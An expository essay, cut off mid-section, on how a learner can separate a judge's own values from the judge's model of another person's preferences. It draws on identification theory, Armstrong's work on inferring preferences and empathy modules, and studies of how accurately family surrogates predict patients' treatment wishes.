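# Separating a judge's own values from their model of another person when learning from third-party judgments

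## The learner, the judge and the target

People often find out what someone wants by asking someone else. A hospital asks a daughter which treatments her unconscious father would accept. A company pays annotators to say whether a remark would offend readers unlike themselves. Each case involves three roles. The target is the agent whose preferences are in question. The judge is a third party who describes, predicts or evaluates the target. The learner, who may be a person, an institution or a computer program, draws conclusions about the target from what the judge says.

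A statement about another person also carries information about the speaker. A woman who says that a legal career would suit her friend may be reporting what she believes her friend wants. She may also be expressing her own respect for the law, or being generous, as she always is. The learner receives a single statement that mixes all of these. The problem is to determine when the learner can recover the target's preferences from it, and what assumptions or further data that requires.

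A learner who watches the target directly already faces a milder form of the problem. The usual computational method assumes that choices roughly follow from a utility function, a numerical score for how much the agent values each outcome, and works backwards from choices to scores. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) extended the method to agents who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. In one of its scenarios, an agent heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Participants suggested that he could not resist, that he did not know of a closer branch, or that he liked this branch better. In a further test, the agent ate doughnuts in two episodes out of three. The model still assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 participants drew the same conclusion.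 A version of the model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts from the same choices. The two versions differed only in their assumptions about how preferences lead to choices. When the learner relies on a judge, the data also depend on how the judge thinks.

### A judgment in three parts

Suppose that Alice, the judge, rates three careers for her friend Bea, the target, on a scale from 0 to 10. She gives law 7, music 4 and teaching 5. A simple model treats her rating r(x) of an option x as a weighted average plus an error:

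r(x) = w · m(x) + (1 − w) · v(x) + e(x)

Here m(x) is the attributed preference, or how much Alice believes Bea values the option. Alice's own value, v(x), is how much she prefers or approves of the option, for herself or for others. The weight w measures how closely the rating follows Alice's beliefs about Bea, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely, apart from error). The last term, e(x), is reporting error, such as noise, slips or a personal habit of scoring high.

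People may not combine their own values and their model of the other person linearly, or with the same weight for every option. The linear form does have a precedent in psychology. *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision-Making* (Tunney and Ziegler, 2015) proposes that a surrogate, someone who decides on another's behalf, considers the choice from several perspectives and decides by a weighted linear rule. The weights in that rule are votes for options, whereas w is used to average scores. They also vary with the surrogate's intentions, her capacity for empathy, the importance of the decision, the chance that she will have to justify it, and how well she thinks she knows the other person. If Tunney and Ziegler are right, w depends on the occasion as well as the judge.

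Now set the error to zero and let w be 0.5. At least two accounts of Alice's ratings fit perfectly.

| Career | Alice's rating | First reading: Bea's values as Alice sees them | First reading: Alice's own values | Second reading: Bea's values as Alice sees them | Second reading: Alice's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Music | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Teaching | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

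On the first reading, Alice thinks that Bea wants law most and music least, and Alice has no preference between the two herself. On the second, she thinks that Bea's ranking is exactly the reverse, with music first and law last, but her own enthusiasm for law outweighs this in her ratings. The two readings are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data, so a careers adviser who had only the ratings would have no reason to choose one over the other.

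### What more data cannot fix

Economists met this kind of problem early. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, named it identifiability and separated two obstacles to learning from observations, the variability of finite samples and the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations.

In Koopmans's first example, an economist sees only a market's prices and quantities, and each pair lies where a demand line crosses a supply line. Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows both true equations. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result as demand, then mixes the two in other proportions and presents that as supply. Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones. If the false equations slope in the directions the economist already knows to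 be right, no amount of data can show that they are false. Alice's ratings are ambiguous in the same way, since a learner can attribute less enthusiasm for law to Bea and more to Alice while keeping the total unchanged.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe a general test. The quantity must have the same value in every state of the world that the assumptions allow and that would generate the observed data. If it doesn't, the values it takes in those states make up its identification region. For Alice's ratings, if w is known to be 0.5, there is no error, and all values lie on the scale from 0 to 10, Bea's attributed preference could be anything from 4 to 10 for law, 0 to 8 for music, and 0 to 10 for teaching.

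Having too little data is a different problem, which more data can fix. If Alice rates the careers on a hundred different days and her errors average out to zero, the learner will know the scores 7, 4 and 5 very precisely but will know no more than before about how they divide. Averaging would not remove a consistent tendency to score high either. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains that a larger sample sharpens the inferences a researcher can already make, but a new kind of inference requires new knowledge of the population or a new kind of data.

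Koopmans gives an example of such an addition, in which rainfall affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. A mixture of the two equations can then no longer pass for the demand equation, because the mixture would include rainfall and the demand equation does not. This works only if rainfall really does affect supply, and a mixture can still pass for the supply equation. For Alice, the counterpart would be an event that changed her own values but not her beliefs about Bea.

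### Asking Alice about herself

The obvious next step is to ask Alice how she rates the careers on her own account. Suppose she answers 6, 6 and 5, and suppose also that these are the values that entered her judgment of Bea. The second supposition is a real assumption, since people can approve for a friend what they would never choose for themselves. Granting it, and still leaving out error, the model rearranges to

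m(x) = v(x) + (r(x) − v(x)) / w

If w is 0.5, Alice's picture of Bea is (8, 2, 5) for law, music and teaching. If w is 0.8, it is (7.25, 3.5, 5). Each value of w gives a different picture, so a learner who does not know w can only narrow Alice's picture down to a line of possibilities.

The line still narrows Bea's scores a great deal. Any w below one third would push her score for music below zero, which the scale doesn't allow. Her score for law must therefore lie between 7 and 9, and her score for music between 0 and 4. Her score for teaching is exactly 5 whatever the weight, because Alice gave it the same score for Bea as for herself. Manski stresses that identification is not all or nothing, and that a researcher who cannot learn a value may still be able to bound it. Law comes first, teaching second and music last at every point on the line, so a learner who needs only the order doesn't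 need to know w. Koopmans has a similar case, in which the relative importance of this year's and last year's income for demand can be learned from the data, but the effect of price cannot.

The ranking stays the same here because of the particular numbers. If Alice had rated the careers 10, 2 and 5 for herself, a weight of 0.8 would give Bea (6.25, 4.5, 5), with law on top, and a weight of 0.5 would give her (4, 6, 5), with music on top. The two careers change places at a weight of 0.625. In general, the order of two options depends on the weight when Alice favors the same option for herself as for Bea, but by a wider margin. A judge who loves the law but recommends it only mildly may be passing on her friend's reluctance, or she may be toning down her own view a little.

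An example from Basse and Bojinov suggests that a learner who could discover the weight would still need to ask Alice about herself. They take a normal distribution with mean πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₂ and variance π² + (1 − π)², and ask which of the three parameters are identifiable. The variance narrows the weight to π or 1 − π. But for any weight, infinitely many pairs of μ₁ and μ₂ produce the same mean. The judge's ratings of someone else don't include the weight or her own values, and the learner needs both.

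### From Alice's picture of Bea to Bea

So far the learner has been inferring m, the preferences Alice believes Bea has, but the goal was to learn Bea's real preferences. That takes two inferences, one from Alice's judgment to m and another from m to Bea's real preferences, and getting the first right doesn't help with the second.

How much Bea really values a career, t(x), does not appear in the equation for Alice's rating. Suppose Alice thinks Bea would rate three careers (8, 2, 5), but Bea, who has never mentioned her evenings at the piano, would rate them (3, 9, 6). Alice gives the same ratings she would give if Bea's real values were (8, 2, 5). As long as Alice's beliefs, values and errors stay fixed, changing Bea's real preferences does not change the data. A learner could know w exactly, or know that Alice is scrupulously honest, and still be unable to learn Bea's real preferences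 from the ratings. Adding more judges does not solve this by itself, because ten friends can share the same false impression.

Manski's discussion of extrapolation describes the same problem in statistical terms. Two models can agree wherever there are data and disagree where there are none, and no test on the existing data will show which is wrong. The researcher can argue about which model is more plausible, or collect data at the points where the models differ. A learner with only Alice's statements has no data on Bea's own answers. To cross the second gap, the learner must either assume that Alice's beliefs follow Bea's preferences, perhaps because they have been close for years, or get a calibration sample of cases in which Bea's own answer is known and check Alice's statements against it.

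In *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* (2015), Tunney and Ziegler report that young adults who hardly knew one another could predict each other's wishes, and that the predictions stayed accurate after a statistical correction for each judge's own preferences. A judgment can therefore contain information about its target, but measuring this accuracy requires the target's own answers.

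### Three questions a judge may be answering

How much of Alice's own outlook enters her ratings depends partly on what the learner asks. Suppose Bea wants a secure income above everything else and wrongly believes that orchestras provide one. If the learner asks what Bea would choose, Alice should rank music first. If the learner asks what would be good for Bea by Bea's own values, Alice should rank music lower, because it wouldn't give Bea the secure income she wants. If the learner asks what Alice thinks is best for Bea, Alice may rank teaching first, because she thinks a life of service is better than a secure one. The instruction "rate these careers for Bea" could mean any of these three questions.

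Law and philosophy both draw these distinctions. Tunney and Ziegler report that the legal expectation in the United States is substituted judgment, under which the surrogate sets her own preferences aside and makes the decision the other person would have made. The best-interest standard in Britain's Mental Capacity Act of 2005 is closer to the third question when a patient's precise wishes are unknown or unreasonable, though it still requires some attention to the patient's values. The second question resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* calls weak paternalism. A weak paternalist would overrule choices that defeat a person's own ends, whereas a strong paternalist would overrule the ends themselves. For example, a weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they really prefer safety to convenience.

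The wording seems to matter in experiments as well. *Predicting and choosing for others* (Smith and Krajbich, 2020) lists the difference between "would" and "should" instructions as one possible reason why earlier studies disagreed about how people go wrong when they choose for others. Smith and Krajbich tracked participants' mouse movements. The other person's preferences showed up earlier in the movement when participants predicted that person's choice, while participants' own preferences showed up earlier when they chose on the person's behalf. Chicago Booth's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others*, an article on the pair's later published study, describes surrogates who often steered towards the option they wanted themselves before correcting course. In the model's terms, a learner who changes the question may change w.

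### Projection and paternalism

A judge's own values can affect her judgment in two ways. Projection is using one's own preference as evidence of what another person prefers. For example, Alice likes law, so she supposes that Bea does too. Paternalism, as used here, is judging what is good for another person by one's own standard, regardless of what one believes they prefer. For example, Alice thinks Bea wants music but still rates law higher. The word usually has a stronger meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's analysis requires that someone interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because she believes it will promote their good. A rating need not interfere with anyone. It resembles this stronger paternalism only in the judge's confidence in her own view of what is good for the other person.

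Projection can make a judge more accurate. If Alice and Bea are alike, Alice's tastes are good evidence about Bea's, and ignoring them would make Alice's model of Bea worse. But psychologists have found that people also rely on projection when it misleads them, for example when relatives predict which treatments a patient would want.

The two routes enter the model at different points. Paternalism lowers w and leaves m alone, so it widens the first gap. Projection works inside m and, where Bea differs from Alice, widens the second. Let s(x) be the picture of Bea that Alice would form from everything except her own tastes, and let p be the share of her own values that she projects:

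m(x) = (1 − p) · s(x) + p · v(x)

Substituting this into the first equation gives s(x) a weight of w(1 − p) in the rating and v(x) the rest, so the ratings depend on w and p only through that product. Suppose s is (8, 2, 5) and Alice's own values are (6, 6, 5). If she projects nothing (p = 0) and gives her own values half the weight in her rating (w = 1/2), her ratings are 7, 4 and 5. They are the same if she projects half of her own values onto Bea (p = 1/2) and reports her belief honestly (w = 1). But she believes that Bea values music at 2 in the first case and at 4 in the second. Even a learner who knew Alice's own values and her other evidence about Bea could not tell from the ratings which belief she held.

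This ambiguity appears in real behaviour. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had some participants decide which payment plans others could choose. Many withheld the impatient options, although they could have left them in and advised against them. When the menu included €15 after half a year, 31% withheld a plan that paid €4 at once and €2 later. Participants who were more patient in their own choices imposed more patience on others. Ambuehl et al. call this pattern ideals-projective paternalism, a term that deliberately covers both people who think that others share their values and people who think that only their own view is valid.

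The experimenters also asked participants what they thought the others would choose if left free. Participants wrongly expected those choices to resemble their own, so they were projecting. But they also took into account what they learned about the others' wishes. They imposed less patience on people who said they were content with being impatient than on people who said they were unhappy about it. An observer who saw only the restrictions could not have inferred either the projection or this response to the others' wishes.

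## Armstrong's proposal to rely on how people read one another

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree on the answer. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems could learn human values, has proposed that a machine should use this ability. His proposal responds to a result he helped prove, that a learner cannot infer what a person wants from their behaviour alone, however much it knows about that behaviour.

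### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), describe a person as a pair. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation. The planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. Together they produce the policy, π, which is the full list of what the person would do in each situation:

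p(R) = π

Even a learner that knows the policy π perfectly cannot recover the reward function R from it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy regardless. Suppose Bea plays the piano every evening. Three explanations fit her behavior: she loves music and plans well, she hates music and plans so perversely that she always does what she likes least, or she has no preferences at all and playing is simply what she does.

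Researchers already knew that many reward functions can make the same action best. A learner can resolve much of that ambiguity by watching a perfect planner act in enough different environments. More environments don't help if the planner might be perverse, because it would be perverse in all of them. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem in their doughnut model by assuming in advance which mistakes people make.

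Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not identify their reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour must generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore rewards. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite.

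They prove these claims for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic account must describe each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later post by Armstrong, argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour does, so the learner must get the rest from somewhere else. One reader objected that human behaviour already contains a lot of information. The reply was that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all of it, and is simpler than any account that allows for mistakes.

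The missing information has to come from normative assumptions, which define what counts as a preference or a mistake. No behavioural data can confirm these assumptions.

### Money or Bob

Xavier O'Rourke devised a more ordinary example, which Armstrong presents in *Poker example*. It also has an Alice, but here she is the target. She is in the last round of a poker game against Bob and has four tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and give up the pot.

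Alice may think Bob is very unlikely to have that pair, or she may take his confident play as a sign that he does. She may want money, or she may want Bob and hope that letting him win will make him more receptive to her later in the evening.

| | She thinks her hand is better | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| She wants money | Call | Fold |
| She wants Bob | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, an observer can rule out two of the four combinations. But both desires remain possible, and so do both beliefs.

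Watching her for longer may not help. A woman who wants Bob might have played to win all evening, thinking he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not help either, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about their poker strategy and their love lives. Armstrong accepts that a wider choice of actions, such as raising the bet, could help an observer tell the four cases apart. But a more realistic game would also allow more beliefs and more motives, such as a dislike of risk or a wish for some of each prize.

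In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concedes that an observer who knew Alice well could probably tell whether she wants Bob or money. The observer could see how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. These clues are useful because the observer already assumes a lot about how people behave when they are in love or after money. In principle, an agent could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. Nobody would recognise such an agent as human, but its behaviour alone would not reveal that it wanted Bob. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

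### The empathy module

Armstrong's practical solution starts from an objection to his own theorem. *Is my result wrong* discusses the objection, which is that people do seem to learn what others want by watching them. The people being watched often confirm that these readings are right, and the readings help predict what they will do next.

Armstrong explains this by supposing that everyone has an empathy module, E, and a prediction module, P. The empathy module takes in someone's behaviour and produces an estimate of their preferences. The prediction module uses that estimate to forecast what they will do. Evolution is lazy, he argues, so these modules differ little from one person to the next. If two observers, H and J, see the same history of K's behaviour in ordinary circumstances, h_K, they will reach similar estimates. K uses much the same module on herself. She has more to go on,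 because her internal history, ȟ_K, includes deliberations that nobody else sees, but her answer is similar too:

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

Here H and J are judges and K is the target. The first approximate equality means that the judges agree, but they could still be wrong, because similar modules can make similar mistakes. The second means that the preferences they attribute to K are close to K's own account of herself. If the second holds, what Alice, the careers judge, thinks Bea wants is close to what Bea wants.

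Good predictions support the second equality less than they seem to. Armstrong notes that E and P evolved together, so we would expect P to predict well from E's output. By the logic of the 2018 theorem, an observer whose E reversed every preference and whose P reversed them back would predict equally well.

*Humans interpreting humans* states the idea as an explicit normative assumption, which Armstrong labels β: if G and H are both human, then G's models of H's preferences and rationality are informative about H's preferences and rationality. He supports it with judgments that almost everyone shares, such as that someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry, that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans, and that someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you.

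*Three anchorings* describes a case in which β would help a learner. People think about the last two digits of their social security number and then say what they would pay for some chocolates, and the digits influence the amount they name. A learner that saw only this behaviour could conclude that people like to pay amounts close to numbers they have just heard. Almost everyone calls the effect a bias instead, and β lets the learner use that judgment. A learner without β could go badly wrong, like the alien imagined in a discussion under *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, which sees people passing up profitable trades and concludes that they do not want to be rich.

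β leaves two things open for a learner who relies on a judge. The first is how much weight to give the judge's beliefs. If Alice believes that Bea would rate music 2 out of 10, the learner has a reason to lower its estimate, but β does not specify by how much. The second is how to infer Alice's beliefs from what she says, which is all the learner has. If her own love of the law has raised her rating of a legal career for Bea, β does not help the learner correct for that.

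### Why the module is part of the definition

In the comments under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a reader asked why it should be easier to learn how people infer values than to learn the values themselves. Armstrong answered that a system that has learned how people infer one another's values can use this to infer anyone's, instead of having to start again with each new person.

He also argued, more philosophically, that people's models of one another's values exist in the world, while the values themselves do not exist there as something a machine could simply find. He therefore considered the parameters of those models part of the definition of human values, as well as a means of discovering them.

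Armstrong's proposal resembles interpretivism, the position in the philosophy of mind that what a person believes depends on the norms by which people interpret one another. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, points out that people attribute beliefs by many different norms, so interpretivists must either stop treating belief as normative by nature or accept that the relevant norms change with the context. Curry writes about beliefs, but preferences raise the same problem. If two communities read the same behaviour differently, a definition based on how people read one another gives the person being judged two sets of preferences, unless it includes a rule for choosing between them.

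Armstrong's equalities describe the normal case, in which everyone's readings of a person's values, including the person's own, roughly agree. They provide no rule for whose reading defines those values when the readings diverge. Suppose Bea has never told anyone about her evenings at the piano. Alice and Bea's other friends put music last among Bea's preferences, but Bea, who knows her own thoughts, puts it first.

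Another reader, commenting on *Is my result wrong*, proposed a definition of values that needs no empathy module. The reader compared a person's values to the files on a computer. A physicist could simulate every transistor without mentioning files, but files are still a useful way to describe what the machine does. The reader suggested assuming that people's actions serve their values better than most other available actions would. This assumption would rule out the perverse planner, who always does what she likes least, but not the absurd reward function that gives 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else. Under that function, every action serves the person's values perfectly, so she can never make a mistake. People using their shared judgment can at least reject that account of her values.

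### The same problem one level up

A commenter under *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised a more serious objection. The commenter argued that a learner must also infer how people infer one another's preferences, and that this procedure is no easier to identify than the preferences. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier and that he had worded his original claim poorly, but he maintained that the problem could still be solved.

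Mindermann and Armstrong proved their 2018 theorem for a target's actions, but their argument can be extended to a judge's verdicts to show what the commenter had in mind. Suppose the learner knows every verdict that Alice would give about every possible friend. Each verdict depends on what she believes about the friend, m, and on a reporting procedure, q, which includes her own values, the weight she gives them and her errors. Any set of beliefs can be paired with a reporting procedure that yields her verdicts, because a procedure can ignore her beliefs.

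Her ratings of 7 for law, 4 for music and 5 for teaching have at least three possible explanations. She may believe that Bea's values are (7, 4, 5) and report them faithfully. She may believe that they are (3, 6, 5) and perversely subtract each score from 10. Or she may have no idea what Bea wants and recite her own tastes. The weighted average from the careers example excludes the second possibility because it does not allow a negative weight on her beliefs. That exclusion is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption that the ratings do not support.

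A preference for simple explanations would make the problem worse. The simplest account of Alice's verdicts is that she believes exactly what she says, because this adds almost nothing to the verdicts themselves. An account that includes separate beliefs, tastes and errors takes longer to write down. A learner that chose the simplest account would therefore take every judgment at face value and never separate Alice's own values from her model of the person she is judging.

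If Alice is always sincere, however, her verdicts reveal what she concludes from each history she sees, so the learner can find out what her empathy module produces, as Armstrong hoped. The commenter replied that a judge can be wrong by her own standards. If she attributes one set of values to someone but would attribute a different set after more thought, a copy of her current reading gives the wrong answer. To correct it, the learner has to know where her reasoning is limited. That means dividing her module into a sound method and a set of mistakes, which is the original problem again.

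Armstrong asked what it could mean for someone to "actually" have the second set of values. The commenter suggested that these are the values a judge would attribute to the person after long reflection and with good information, but admitted that a judge who is still reflecting cannot use this definition. The two therefore disagreed about what a person's values are, as well as how to learn them. If a person's values are whatever people now read in them, Alice's reading helps determine Bea's values. If they are what people would conclude on reflection, Alice's reading is evidence that can be wrong, and the learner needs to know how it goes wrong.

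### Looking inside the algorithm

Armstrong's main reply is that the theorem applies to learners who see only behaviour. Two programs can behave identically and work differently inside, and a learner who can inspect them has more to go on. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, he writes the poker player as a short program:

P_win = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂

The first term, h₁, estimates her chance of winning from her own cards and the cards on the table, as if Bob's hand were random. The second, h₂, draws on Bob's behavior. The number a sets the weight of each term. The program calls if P_win is above 0.5 and folds otherwise. It calls when a is 1, because it relies on the cards, and folds when a is 0, because it relies on Bob's confidence. Reversing the test, so that the program calls when P_win is low, reverses both moves. A program designed to win that relies on the cards therefore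 makes the same move as one designed to lose that relies on Bob's confidence, though anyone who reads the code can tell them apart.

Armstrong points out that reading the code also requires interpretation, since the label P_win is only a name. A learner could discover that h₂ changes with Bob's apparent confidence and still not know whether the program treats confidence as a sign of a good hand or a bad one. If the program treats Bob as a skilled bluffer, his confidence is a sign of a bad hand, and a program that seems to fold to save money is really folding to lose. Armstrong suggests looking at how h₂ learns. If h₂ adjusts in the right direction each time Bob reveals his cards, it is probably an estimate of his hand.

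Armstrong's second example is closer to the problem of a judge who misreads a target. In the word game Codenames, Bob has to lead Alice to the word "Dolphin", and the other remaining words are "New York", "Comet" and "Lice". He gives the clue "Aquatic". Alice consults her model of how Bob associates words and picks "New York", because it is on the coast. Suppose her model gets worse with every round. She may be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or losing on purpose with a good one. To tell which, Armstrong would look at where the faulty part is. If it belongs to a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, she is probably trying to understand him and failing.

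A system that learns from a judge needs this kind of evidence because, with it, the system could tell a sincere mistake about the target from a verdict that reflects something else. Armstrong bases the approach on what he calls proto-preferences. A proto-preference is a person's mental model of a real or imagined situation, together with the person's labeling of some outcomes in it as better or worse. He acknowledges that counting these as the person's real preferences, once any conflicts between them are settled, is itself a normative assumption.

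The commenter replied that the learner must still decide which models and labels belong to whom. When Alice thinks about Bea, she may be running something like a small copy of Bea, with its own preferences. The learner has to exclude those preferences to learn Alice's, or isolate them from the rest of Alice's to learn Bea's. If Alice projects her own preferences onto Bea, the copy will contain some of them, and finding its boundary would not remove them. Another reader suggested that human brains probably understand other people by simulating them, on the simple assumption that humans are humans, and doubted that extracting this assumption would help a learner much.

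Brain-scanning technology is a further obstacle. Armstrong had suggested that scans could show which concepts a person is using. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to manage the necessary measurements within ten years, and Armstrong admitted that he may have been "a bit glib". Even so, the commenter said they were more optimistic about this approach to value learning than about any other. Armstrong kept the inner models in his later research agenda. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the agenda as starting from simple preferences, tying each one to the model the person was using at the time, and combining them into a single utility function.

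### Where the readings fail

Armstrong accepts that people's empathy modules are similar but not identical. *Is my result wrong* cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller, which found that Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. Individuals also differ. Mindermann and Armstrong cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in the same problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They conclude that any division of behaviour into preferences and mistakes also contains information about the culture, personality and history of whoever made it. Even a judge's sincere description of the target therefore reveals something about the judge.

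How much the modules vary may depend on how they develop. Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* explains empathy as a by-product of how brains learn what is rewarding, and questions the common assumption that it is a special module that evolved separately. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes this explanation. If Conjecture is right, the similarity of people's modules may depend on shared experience as well as shared biology, and a judge may be worse at reading people from very different backgrounds.

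The modules also work best in typical situations. Armstrong expects them to fail for people who have radically altered their own minds, for mergers of humans and machines, and for AI systems. He counts people in seventh-century China as typical compared with the full range of possible minds, though he thinks their ways of thinking would seem very alien today.

One reader said that people overrate their ability to guess what others want. Armstrong accepted this but replied that people still agree with one another far more than random agents would. Another reader asked how he knew that a machine trained on human readings would do badly in unfamiliar situations. He answered by analogy that chess masters did not find it easy to write chess programs, and that the programs they wrote could not play other games. His claim was a plausible but untested prediction, and both he and the reader thought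 an experiment would be worthwhile.

Programmers face these limits without always noticing them. Suppose someone trains a program to detect clickbait. She collects examples and adjusts the settings until the results look right. Every example reflects her judgment that readers would click on the article but would not really want to read it. She is the judge, and the readers are the targets. Armstrong argues that she is putting her own judgments into the program, though she may think of the adjustments as debugging. He does not object, as long as she checks whether people tend to disagree about such cases and does not expect the program to work well on very different material.

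### Inferring values from other values

Paul de Font-Reaulx is more optimistic about unfamiliar situations. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he observes that people can predict how someone they have never met would value things that person has never considered. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, which he infers from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health.

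He proposes that machines make the same kind of inference. The value of an outcome, V(o), is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things she values:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its expected impacts

Suppose Miriam scores having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 40% to 10%. The vaccine's impact is (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.4) = 3. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, she values it at 3. A learner that has her score for the flu and her beliefs about the vaccine can calculate this without observing her choices about vaccination.

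The inference is less secure in the other direction. A learner given only that Miriam values the vaccine at 3 cannot determine whether she expects it to protect her or thinks it does nothing and likes being vaccinated anyway, because both fit the formula. To decide, the learner needs either information about her beliefs or the assumption that people value vaccines for their effects. De Font-Reaulx assumes that people's values fit together rationally, and Mindermann and Armstrong would count this as a normative assumption.

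De Font-Reaulx's optimism and Armstrong's caution are partly compatible. The scorpion is an unfamiliar outcome for a familiar kind of person, and so are the unprecedented catastrophes that he thinks a machine could learn to avoid on our behalf. Armstrong worries most about unfamiliar kinds of minds, whose basic values an observer could not take for granted.

A judge can also be wrong about what the target believes or can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers this possibility for people who rate the behaviour of AI systems. They may judge an action by what they think the system can do next rather than by what an ideal system would do. Two judges with the same values could then give different verdicts because they attribute different planners to the same agent.

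De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone satisfy a desire that rests on a false belief. Suppose a man values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. A machine could correctly infer both his desire and his mistake and still have to decide whether to help him smoke.

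## Family members who predict a patient's treatment wishes

Armstrong's proposal assumes that, in ordinary cases, what other people think a person wants is close to what she would say herself. Medical researchers have tested this for predictions of patients' treatment wishes. When a patient cannot communicate, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a spouse or an adult child, which treatments the patient would accept. The surrogate is the judge and the patient is the target. Researchers question families while the patient can still answer, so they can compare the surrogate's prediction with both the patient's own wish and what the surrogate would want.

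### How often surrogates are right

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the standard of substituted judgment into the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she were able to, and the normative claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. Studies of accuracy test only how well surrogates answer the counterfactual question.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the usual method for testing how well surrogates, the people who would decide for a patient, predict her wishes. Researchers present a hypothetical scenario, such as a stroke that leaves the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The patient says which treatments she would want, and the surrogate separately predicts her answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate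 decision makers*, combined 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing how much patients differ from one another. A later study with a similar title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, offered 200 pairs a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates were right in 96% of cases. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes every time would have done better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each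 side says yes:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this scenario, chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement, so kappa was only 0.18. It was −0.02 in another of the study's four scenarios.

The largest of the surrogate studies, *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007), has the same feature. It used telephone interviews with 2,750 married couples, mostly in their sixties. The surrogate in each couple was the spouse who had finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Both spouses imagined having a serious illness with very low chances of survival. In one scenario they were in severe and constant pain but mentally intact. In the other they had little pain but could barely speak, walk or recognise others. They chose between continuing all treatment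 and stopping all treatment that prolonged life, and the surrogates also predicted their spouses' choices.

Surrogates were wrong about 26% of the time in the pain scenario and 13% in the impairment scenario. We can use the published figures to compare surrogates with two simpler ways of predicting.

| Way of predicting the spouse's wish | Correct, severe pain | Correct, cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
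| The surrogate's actual prediction | 74.1% | 87.0% |
| The surrogate's own wish | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| "Stop treatment" for everyone | 79.9% | 92.5% |

The percentages come from slightly different groups because some people answered "I don't know" to some questions. Still, the surrogates, most of whom had been married for decades, predicted less accurately than someone who knew only what most people want. If they had given their own wishes as their predictions, they would have been almost as accurate in the first scenario and equally accurate in the second.

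### Whose wish the prediction follows

Accuracy does not reveal what surrogates base their predictions on. Researchers investigate this with a regression, which finds the numbers a, b and c that best reproduce the predictions from the two wishes:

prediction = a + b · (patient's wish) + c · (surrogate's own wish) + error

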